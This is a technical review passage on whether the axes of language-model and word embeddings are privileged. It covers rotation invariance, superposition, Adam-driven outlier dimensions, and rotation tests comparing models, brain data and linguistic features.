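A model's axes can be special only if something in its architecture or training favours them over other directions. The training objective of a static word embedding does not favour its axes.

### Rotating word vectors leaves the loss unchanged

fastText learns a word vector $\mathbf{w}$ for each word, which researchers use as its embedding, and a separate context vector $\mathbf{c}$ for the same word when it occurs near others. The loss depends on these vectors only through the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Multiplying both kinds by the same rotation matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ leaves every dot product as it was:

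$$(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{w})\cdot(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

The last step holds because $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}$ is the identity matrix for every rotation. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the vectors' coordinates to (2.12, 0.71) and (2.83, −1.41), but their dot product is still 5. The same is true for fastText, which uses spelling by summing the vectors of character sequences, because rotating each of those vectors also rotates their sum.

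*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives the same identity for any model that uses two matrices only through their product. If the rows of $\mathbf{U}$ are word vectors and the rows of $\mathbf{V}$ are context vectors, $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top$ contains all their dot products, and $(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{Q})(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{Q})^\top = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top$ for any orthogonal matrix $\mathbf{Q}$. Every set of trained vectors therefore belongs to an infinite family with the same loss. If tense lies along one axis in one member, it is spread over many axes in most of the others.

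Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it makes no sense to analyse the basis directions of word embeddings. They point out that one could multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, and apply the inverse to the weights that follow without changing the model's output. Even the relative sizes of the dimensions are therefore arbitrary. They suggest studying other directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

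By this argument, the loss does not favour embeddings in which tense lines up with an axis, but the starting values or the training algorithm could still favour some members of the family over others.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is another reason why a dimension might not correspond to one property. Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks that compress a list of features $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

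$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}$ is the direction that stores one feature, $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network stores three features in two dimensions, with feature A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0, −1), and $\mathbf{b} = 0$.

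| Active features | Stored vector | A, B, C before ReLU | A, B, C after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (0, −1) | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers every feature unless B and C occur together, in which case they cancel out. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in only 0.25% of cases, so storing a third feature is worth the occasional error.

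The gain depends on how rare the features are. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs like B and C. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because nothing removes the interference.

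In the example, all three features lie along axes, but the second dimension is still polysemantic because it is positive for B and negative for C. Other arrangements prevent the features from all lying along axes. If three features point 120 degrees apart, at most one can lie along an axis.

Superposition can occur with or without special axes. The toy network's reconstruction depends only on $\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{W}$, which stays the same when the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ rotate together. The arrangement in the table could therefore have any orientation, and after a 45-degree rotation each dimension would respond to all three features.

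In the toy networks, common, important features were the first to get their own directions. Tense and number are marked on a large share of words, so by the same logic, such grammatical attributes should be less prone to superposition than rare topics. Their directions still need not line up with the axes.

### Nonlinear functions and MLP neurons

A function that acts on each number separately makes the choice of axes matter. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). With the axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector is (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). No rotation can turn one result into the other, because rotation preserves length and their lengths are 1 and 0.

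This gives MLP neurons their privileged basis, though Elhage and colleagues note that superposition may outweigh the incentive to align with it.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether trained activations follow the axes that the activation function acts along. The experiments used small autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along a chosen set of axes instead of the usual ones. Bird counted the activation vectors within about 26 degrees of a direction as that direction rotated through planes containing pairs of the chosen axes.

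Before training, the counts were very low throughout. After training, they peaked at the axes of the activation function, and the vectors showed no alignment with the usual axes. To rule out other causes, Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation. This is good evidence that the activation function can determine which axes matter, though the networks were far smaller than a language model. Activations clustered around only some of the axes, and clustering near an axis does not by itself give the axis a meaning.

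### Why hard tasks could make single units match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that nonlinear functions also make separately trained networks develop matching units. Contravariance is the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Two networks that solve a hard task should therefore resemble each other.

Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if each unit in one layer is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other. Randomly rotating one layer's activations preserves weak alignment but generally destroys strong alignment.

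Their main theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear function. With ReLU, a unit's output is flat while its input is negative and then rises, so it has a kink at zero. Suppose a unit in network A has its kink at an input of 1, and the corresponding unit in network B has its kink at 2. Stretching or shifting A's output cannot move the kink, and adding a linear function cannot remove it. Two layers with kinks in different places therefore cannot be weakly aligned after the ReLU.

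It follows that every unit in A that the task uses must have a match in B. A unit counts as used if the task's inputs push it both above and below zero and its output affects the next layer. If $m$ is the smallest number of used units that can solve the task to the required accuracy, and $d$ is the width of A's layer, then

$$\text{share of A's units with a match} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

If a task needs at least 1,500 of a layer's 2,000 units, at least 75% of the units must match, while an easy task that needs only 100 guarantees that 5% match.

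The theorem assumes that the two networks are already weakly aligned. A further result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes weak alignment only at a late layer. If the earlier layers are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, alignment carries back through them for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

The assumption of minimality is the argument's main weakness for language models. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing it to future experiments, such as narrowing or pruning a layer to see when performance drops. They suspect that large models use many of their units because performance keeps improving with size, but that does not show that any particular layer lacks redundant units.

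Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem predicts only that units recur, not that they correspond to identifiable linguistic properties. In a transformer, it covers the MLP and attention blocks but not the residual stream, where Yamins and Nayebi derive only weak alignment. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes of the residual stream match across models better than random rotations of them do. If so, something other than this theorem must explain the match.

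### Heavy tails along the residual stream's axes

In 2023, Anthropic investigated why some dimensions of the residual stream have extreme values. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions had an absolute value above 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. If the stream's axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over all of them rather than concentrated in a few.

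To avoid relying on a threshold, the team measured *kurtosis*, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a vector with $d$ numbers and an average of $\bar{x}$,

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

If features point in random directions, the numbers in a vector should behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to extreme values because it is calculated from fourth powers. In a vector of 1,280 otherwise normal values, moving one value to 10 standard deviations from the mean raises the kurtosis to about 9, and moving it to 30 raises the kurtosis to about 220.

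The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3. Something had therefore aligned the extreme values with the axes.

Layer normalisation was one possible cause. It rescales the vector before each block and has a separate learned scale for each dimension. The team replaced it with a version that works the same way on any set of axes. The model performed as well as before, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

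Another suspect was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which could make it useful to keep large and small numbers in separate dimensions. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. The team then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks:

| Model | Kurtosis along the stream's axes | Kurtosis along the axes the blocks compute in |
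|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Same axes |
| One rotation shared by all blocks | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A different rotation at every read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

All three models performed about equally well, so a transformer does not need special axes to work. The tails appeared along the axes in which the blocks computed, and they were heavy only when all the blocks shared the same axes. The extreme values therefore seem to build up across layers.

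After ruling out the other candidate causes, the team tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the model's weights in training. They did not train a model without Adam, and they acknowledged that the cause could be something they had not identified.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises with that weight. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's own gradients:

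$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient of weight $\theta_i$, $v_i$ is a running average of the square of that gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 1). Gradient descent moves in that direction whichever axes describe the weights. Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its absolute value, so it moves in the direction (1, 1).

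If the axes are turned by 45 degrees before training, the direction (3, 1) becomes (2.83, −1.41), so Adam moves in the direction (1, −1). In the original coordinates, that is (1.41, 0). The starting point and slope are the same, but Adam moves in a direction 45 degrees away from the one it took with the original axes.

Adam breaks rotational symmetry because it squares each coordinate of the gradient separately. Singh notes that if one reorders the coordinates or flips their signs, Adam's updates change in the same way, but not if one mixes the coordinates. If Adam instead divided every weight's update by one shared number, its updates would rotate with the coordinates under any rotation.

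Singh tested this on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. An attention head compares words through the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both leaves the head's output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such rotations, and control pairs that differed only by tiny random changes to the weights.

With Adam, the rotated pairs diverged about 10,000 times as much as the control pairs at the first step. By the end of training, the matrix products inside the heads differed by 56%. With gradient descent, or with a single shared scale, the rotated pairs diverged no more than the control pairs. Adam's solution therefore depends on the axes, but features don't necessarily end up along them.

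In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024), Caples and Neuhaus ran the experiment that Anthropic had not run. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once using Adam and once using gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

The gradient descent model reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps, so a worse fit cannot explain the missing tails. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the tails in a model of this kind. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive, but the model is tiny, and they do not explain how Adam pulls features towards the axes.

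Adam may also help make the word vectors inside a language model anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more in some directions than in others. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that Adam's division by squared gradients contributes to this, and their modified optimiser produced better embeddings. The rotation argument for fastText therefore may not extend to word vectors that a transformer learns with Adam.

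### Outlier dimensions and their cause

An *outlier dimension* has values that are far larger or more variable than in other dimensions. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found that BERT and similar models have a few outlier dimensions, at the same positions in every layer. The layer normalisation parameters for these dimensions were unusually large from early in training. Disabling these parameters badly damaged the models' predictions, although they made up less than 0.0001% of the weights.

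Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*. Disabling 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters lowered its performance by nearly 30% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A token's values in the outlier dimensions also correlated with how often the token appeared in the training data. A probe could use such a dimension to separate common words from rare ones, which would help it predict any grammatical label whose values differ in frequency.

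The outliers can also contain information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned language models and found that the outliers from the original training persisted. A single outlier dimension was sometimes enough to perform the new task with few errors. But fine-tuning teaches the model the task, so the result does not show that the dimension held this information beforehand.

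Much recent work concerns *massive activations*, extreme values at one token, usually the first in a text. Attention blocks tend to put surplus attention on that token, called an *attention sink*, when no other token is relevant. Massive activations are a narrower phenomenon than outlier dimensions, but they also occur along a few axes of the residual stream.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that chance in training determines which dimensions have the largest values at the sink token. They compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The largest values were in dimensions 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the same three dimensions already had the largest values after about 4,000 of the 143,000 training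 steps.

The order of an embedding's dimensions is arbitrary, even when the model is trained with Adam, so a dimension in one model can have a counterpart with the same role at a different position in another.

McClendon and colleagues also measured what keeps these dimensions large. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A dimension stays large only if the gradient enlarges the weights that write to it at least as quickly as weight decay shrinks them. In Pythia, the raw gradient was about 100 times too weak to do this. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which is also small when the gradient is small but steady. After this division, the effect was strong enough to maintain the large dimensions but stayed near zero for random ones. This explains how a dimension stays large, but not why some large dimensions stay large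 longer than others.

Weight decay also affected the final size. In models with 51 million parameters, the peak of the largest dimension was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak.

Results from larger models also suggest that the optimiser contributes to outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using an optimiser other than Adam and found none of the usual outliers. *S2D* (2026) reviews similar evidence and concludes that the directions of outliers carry meaning, while their extreme size is mostly an artefact of optimisation.

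But Adam is only part of the cause. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture make activations much smaller even with Adam and an otherwise standard training recipe. It explains outliers as a way to rescale the rest of the vector. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so one very large number shrinks all the others. If the architecture provides another way to rescale, the outlier is no longer necessary.

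Massive activations and attention sinks do not always occur together. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, cites a change to the attention formula that removes the sink but leaves the massive activations in place.

These findings are compatible if the architecture makes a few very large values useful to the model, Adam helps concentrate those values on individual axes, and which axes they fall on is random. This explanation doesn't require tense or gender to lie along an axis. Adam might also align grammatical features with axes, but measuring kurtosis cannot show whether it does, because a few extreme values are enough to raise it.

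### Distorted similarities and rankings

Researchers often compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

Suppose that 767 dimensions vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one more equals 50 for every word. Without the last dimension, two unrelated words would have a cosine similarity near 0. Including it raises their dot product to about 2,500 and each squared length to about 3,267, so their similarity becomes about 0.77. Nearly every pair of words would look similar because of a dimension that does not distinguish between them.

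In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) report that one to three dimensions often dominate the similarity scores of contextual embeddings, and that these are often not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, largely corrects the distortion in the scores. If a dominant dimension also varies with word frequency, uncorrected scores will partly measure whether two words are equally common.

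The problem also occurs in newer models, but its extent varies. Li and Subramani found absolute values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while hundreds were needed in models without them.

Outlier dimensions also distort any ranking that ignores scale. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 30 within each tense, and its averages for past and present differ by 3. In a second dimension, the standard deviation is 1 and the averages differ by 2. The Probeless method of Antverg and Belinkov ranks the first dimension higher because its averages differ by more. Yet if the values are normally distributed, the first dimension predicts tense with 52% accuracy and the second with 84%.

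Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units with a t-test, which avoids this problem because it divides by the spread within each group. The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also takes each dimension's variance into account.

Ablation experiments that compare selected dimensions with random ones have a related weakness. A random 1% of dimensions has only a 1% chance of including any particular outlier. If the selected set happens to contain one, zeroing that set could do far more damage than zeroing most random sets, regardless of what its other dimensions do. A fairer control would use random dimensions that match the selected ones in magnitude and variance.

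Discarding outlier dimensions is risky because Rudman and colleagues found task information in them. Standardising keeps that information while removing the advantage these dimensions get from their larger scale.

### Why fastText looked more focal than BERT

There are more theoretical reasons to expect special axes in BERT than in fastText. BERT was trained with Adam, and its blocks contain elementwise functions. fastText's objective does not change under rotation, and it was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which does not favour any axes either. Yet Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 10 dimensions of fastText were enough to predict an attribute, compared with about 35 of BERT.

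The simplest explanation is that the count does not measure whether axes are special. Some concentration occurs by chance even when the axes are arbitrary, and fastText's shorter vectors increase it.

Spelling could add to the effect, since shared endings such as *-ed* may push fastText's averages for past and present tense further apart. In the earlier calculation for a random direction in 300 dimensions, increasing this distance from 4 to 8 standard deviations raises the accuracy of the ten best coordinates from 82% to 97%. Tense would then look highly focal even though no axis was special.

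But spelling cannot be the whole explanation, because many languages also mark number with endings, yet BERT held more information about number with 50 dimensions. Repeating the study with static embeddings that do not use spelling would show how much spelling contributes.

The difference could also arise because the Gaussian probe underestimated variances more in BERT's longer vectors, and because multilingual BERT had to represent many languages in the same space. Both could spread the measured information over more dimensions. This would explain why BERT looked less focal than fastText, but not why so few dimensions were enough for fastText.

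The axes of fastText may still be slightly special. If a program draws each starting value separately from a uniform range, the starting vectors fill a cube, which, unlike a sphere, looks different after a rotation. Bird lists initialisation among the possible sources of a privileged basis. It is unknown whether such a small asymmetry would survive training or have anything to do with grammar.

No published study appears to settle which of these explanations is right. Repeating the fastText test on randomly rotated embeddings would narrow them down. If about 10 dimensions were still enough after rotation, special axes could not be the reason so few are needed.

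## Rotating the axes to test whether they matter

A random rotation gives a model new axes while keeping every distance and angle between its vectors. If the original axes are arbitrary, the new ones should be just as good at matching an outside target, such as a grammatical label or the units of another model. If the match gets worse, the original axes were special in some way. Network Dissection found that a rotation removed most of the concept detectors in an image classifier.

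Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that most standard measures of similarity between networks cannot detect this loss, because they depend only on the geometry of the vectors. For example, many filters in AlexNet's first layer detect edges. After a random rotation, few of them look like edge detectors, but the standard measures still rate the rotated filters as equivalent to the originals.

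### Matching each target to one axis

De Varda and colleagues ran a rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models. They recorded a model's vectors for a set of sentences or words, which gave a table with one column per dimension. The target was a second table for the same inputs. For each target column $j$, they found the best-matching dimension $m(j)$ on training data, then scored that pair on held-out data:

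$$m(j) = \arg\max_i \left|\rho\left(X_i^{\text{train}}, Y_j^{\text{train}}\right)\right|, \qquad s = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y} \sigma_j\,\rho\left(X_{m(j)}^{\text{test}}, Y_j^{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $X_i$ is a dimension of the model, $Y_j$ is one of the $d_Y$ target columns, and $\rho$ is their correlation. $\sigma_j$ is the sign of the training correlation, so a dimension that falls when the target rises also counts as a match. The held-out data are necessary because the best of several hundred dimensions will correlate by chance with almost any target on the data used to choose it.

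They computed this score for the native axes and for ten random rotations. They also rotated the axes partway. Any rotation of 768 dimensions consists of turns in 384 separate planes, and a partial rotation $Q^\alpha$ multiplies every angle by $\alpha$, so a 90-degree turn becomes 9 degrees at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the native axes are special, the score should fall gradually as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

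Finally, they used gradient descent to learn the rotation with the highest score, which gives an estimate of the ceiling.

An idealised case shows how to read the three scores. Suppose that a model's vectors form a round cloud in 768 dimensions, and that the target is exactly each point's position along some direction. The scores would then be:

| Direction of the target | Native axes | Random rotation | Best rotation |
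|---|---|---|---|
| Along one axis | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Spread evenly over 4 axes | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Spread evenly over 35 axes | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A random rotation still gives a score above zero because one of the 768 new axes always lies fairly close to the target. The third row is the most relevant to focal properties. A property confined to 35 of the 768 dimensions would score only 0.05 higher on the native axes than on rotated ones, because the test uses a single axis for each target. A property can therefore be quite localised even when the difference is small.

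### Other language models as the target

The 12 models are four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba (a design without attention), and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The largest has 3 billion parameters. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models, and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. They used 627 ordinary sentences as inputs.

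Alignment averaged 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). It was higher with the native axes in all 12 pairs, and in every pair it tended to fall as the rotation increased.

The difference is consistent but small. At a correlation of 0.27, one unit accounts for about 7% of another's variance, compared with about 6% at 0.25. The p-value of 0.0005 is the lowest the test can give with 12 pairs, so it reflects the agreement among pairs rather than the size of the difference. The pairs are also not independent, since they all include the same Pythia model.

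The two Pythia models matched each other better than any other pair did, scoring 0.30 with the native axes. But rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore makes two models more alike, but apparently doesn't make their individual axes matter more.

An average over hundreds of target units can also hide large differences between them. A gain of 0.02 could mean that every unit matches slightly better on the native axes, or that 5% of the units match better by 0.4 and the rest match no better. In the second case, a few dimensions would recur across models while most were arbitrary.

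### Brain responses as the target

Brains are a target that shares neither architecture nor training method with the models. The data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called *voxels*. Participants had read the same 627 sentences in two experiments. De Varda and colleagues used voxels in the brain's language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, and selected those that responded most consistently when a participant reread a sentence.

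Randomly rotating the models lowered the average alignment from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments.

The correlations are low partly because the brain data are noisy. Even for the selected voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. In the second experiment, the advantage of the native axes became marginal when the team required matches to be positively correlated. They trace this to the largest GPT-2, whose late-layer dimensions all vary together in one shared direction.

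With all voxels in the language network included, the native axes scored 0.044 and 0.047, random rotations 0.037 and 0.036, and the best rotations, which give the estimated ceiling, 0.057 and 0.067. The native axes were therefore about a third of the way from a random rotation to the ceiling.

### Linguistic features as the target

Recurring axes may not correspond to any nameable linguistic property, so de Varda and colleagues also used labels and ratings as targets. They tested word endings using invented words with correct or incorrect endings. For syntax, they took one task from each of the 12 broad classes in BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used for ablation. A third set tested hypernymy, the relation between a word and its category, with pairs such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other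 gems".

The remaining targets were people's ratings of 13,372 English words. Perceptual ratings cover six senses, including sight, touch and awareness of one's own body. Affective ratings cover how pleasant, arousing and controllable people find the thing a word refers to.

| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Models with a positive difference | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
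| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Hypernymy | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Affective ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes did better than random ones for every kind of feature, but the best rotation did far better than both in every model. Most of the structure related to these features therefore does not line up with single native axes.

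For a single yes-or-no label, a rotation can place an axis along any direction, so the ceiling is roughly the score of a linear probe that uses the whole vector. The gap therefore means only that such a probe does better than the best single dimension, and it would be large whether the feature was spread across ten dimensions or 700.

De Varda and colleagues also checked whether the best rotations for different features conflict. They learned one rotation for all 16 feature tasks at once, and its average scores were within 0.015 of those for separate rotations. However, the tasks contain only 23 target columns, and even the smallest models have 768 dimensions, more than enough to give each column its own axis. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can do this for every feature.

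Within syntax, the advantage of the native axes ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 and was statistically significant for eight of the 12 tasks. It seemed larger for agreement and irregular word forms than for tasks that depend only on sentence structure, such as binding, which concerns what a pronoun can refer to. This suggests that morphosyntax may align more closely with the axes than other syntax does. But the label in these tasks is whether a sentence is grammatical, so a dimension could match it by responding to errors, without representing number or tense.

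The scores also average over layers, which hides some variation. For word endings, the difference rose from 0.019 a quarter of the way through the models to 0.084 at the last layer, where it was positive in all 12 models.

### Sparser readout weights

A test that uses one axis per target misses most cases where a feature depends on a small group of dimensions. De Varda and colleagues therefore also measured *readout sparsity*, meaning how strongly a linear predictor concentrates its weight on a few dimensions. They trained the predictor on the whole vector, with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and computed the excess kurtosis of the weights.

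This measure would be about 19 for a predictor that used 35 of 768 dimensions with weights of equal size, half positive and half negative, and near 0 for a random direction. It can therefore distinguish these two cases, which score almost the same on the matching test.

In every model, the weights were sparser with the native axes than with random rotations, for both the yes-or-no labels and the ratings. The team divided each dimension by its standard deviation before training, so differences in scale cannot explain the result.

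This part of the study is closest to intrinsic probing, and it supports the idea that the native axes concentrate some linguistic information. It does not show how many dimensions are needed, because a few large weights can produce a high kurtosis even if the many small ones also matter. Some of the large weights could also belong to dimensions that only cancel noise in others.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that sparse readouts could help a model by limiting interference between features. They did not test this, and a sparse probe does not show that later layers read the features from a few dimensions.

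### Extreme values

A few extreme values can make native axes look special for reasons unrelated to language. De Varda and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, leaving out the first token, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the others, and including them inflated the results.

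An outlier dimension could have a similar effect on ordinary tokens. Suppose 767 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and one dimension, unrelated to the target, has a standard deviation of 50. On the native axes, the outlier's variance stays in one dimension, and the matching procedure can exclude that dimension. A random rotation spreads the variance over all the axes and raises the average variance of each from about 1 to about 4.3. Correlations with the target then fall by roughly half, even if the target's direction has no special relation to the native axes.

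Standardising each dimension before the rotation prevents this. De Varda and colleagues standardise the dimensions, and the order of their description suggests that they do so before rotating them. If so, a single large dimension cannot explain their results.

Averaging over tokens also limits the test. If a sentence has a plural subject and a singular object, the average vector mixes the two, so a dimension that tracks each noun's grammatical number might not stand out. Applying the test to the vectors of single words would be more informative about attributes such as number.

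### Growth during training

To find out when the native axes become special, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that were the same size but trained from different random seeds. They did this at 29 checkpoints during training for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Before training, the native axes scored 0.003 higher than random rotations on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the end of training, at 143,000 steps, the average difference had grown to 0.014, with increases in all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps and continued to the last checkpoint, so models trained for longer may have a larger difference.

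The growth in the native axes' advantage does not simply follow the overall match between models. In the four larger sizes, the advantage slowly increased, while the match between single dimensions peaked within the first 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered.

The near-zero starting value suggests that the architecture alone contributes little. This fits the evidence that Adam concentrates extreme values on individual axes. De Varda and colleagues propose that Adam could also affect meaning by leading a dimension of the residual stream to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons. The dimension would then respond to the same things as those neurons, and Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that MLP neurons can match across models. One could test the proposal by checking whether the dimensions that match best across models receive their input from MLP neurons that also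 match.

In research on vision and the brain, Robinson (2025) likewise concludes that whether specialised units like those in the brain emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on architecture.

### Vision, hearing and the sensory cortex

Language researchers took the rotation test from research on perception. Khosla and Williams compared pairs of image classifiers that differed in random seed, architecture or training images. As they rotated one network's axes, the match between its single units and the other network's fell steadily in every comparison, in both early and late layers.

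They also identified a weakness in scores that match each unit to its best partner, as the score for language models does. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and a third contains copies of the units in both. Each of the first two would match the third perfectly. A wide network tends to look similar to every other network for the same reason. Their own measure limits how often a unit can serve as a partner, and gives a score of 0.5 in this example. The weakness makes it hard to compare the absolute scores of models with different widths, but it does not affect the comparison between native and rotated axes, because a rotation leaves the number of dimensions unchanged.

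Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to brain recordings and to convolutional networks trained on natural sensory inputs. They found that the axes were consistent across people, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks that process the same sense. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

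De Varda and colleagues, citing the 2026 journal version, say that the native axes in sensory cortex and vision networks are much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. They suggest that language may need the same dimensions to serve many purposes at once, from word endings to reasoning, which would favour a more mixed code.

The type of unit could also explain the difference, since convolutional units have a privileged basis by design and residual stream dimensions do not. Repeating the comparison with the MLP neurons of language models would help separate the effect of language from the effect of architecture.

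Special axes may also help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for differing from them. For every layer tested, the networks trained to match were more accurate. However, the similarity score also depends on the information in the layer as a whole, so the networks trained to differ may have lost useful information as well as the reference axes. Training networks to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference would isolate the effect of the axes.

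### Many workable sets of axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested image classifiers in two ways and got more mixed results. First, they applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinear function in a convolutional network with 92% accuracy. They froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, as it should have if all axes worked equally well. When they rotated successive layers this way, the network did about as badly as one whose frozen layers had random weights.

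This seems to conflict with the scene classifier from the Network Dissection team, which lost almost no accuracy when its upper layers were trained on rotated units. But that rotation came after the nonlinear function, so the next layer could undo it. A rotation before the function changes which values the function sets to zero, and later layers can't recover the information lost there. The experiment by Brown and colleagues therefore shows that the axes matter to the nonlinear function, but this finding does not carry over to the residual stream.

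Their second test compared networks trained from different random starting points. They paired the units of two networks one to one to maximize total covariance. The match was far from perfect and stayed nearly constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the match between two untrained networks.

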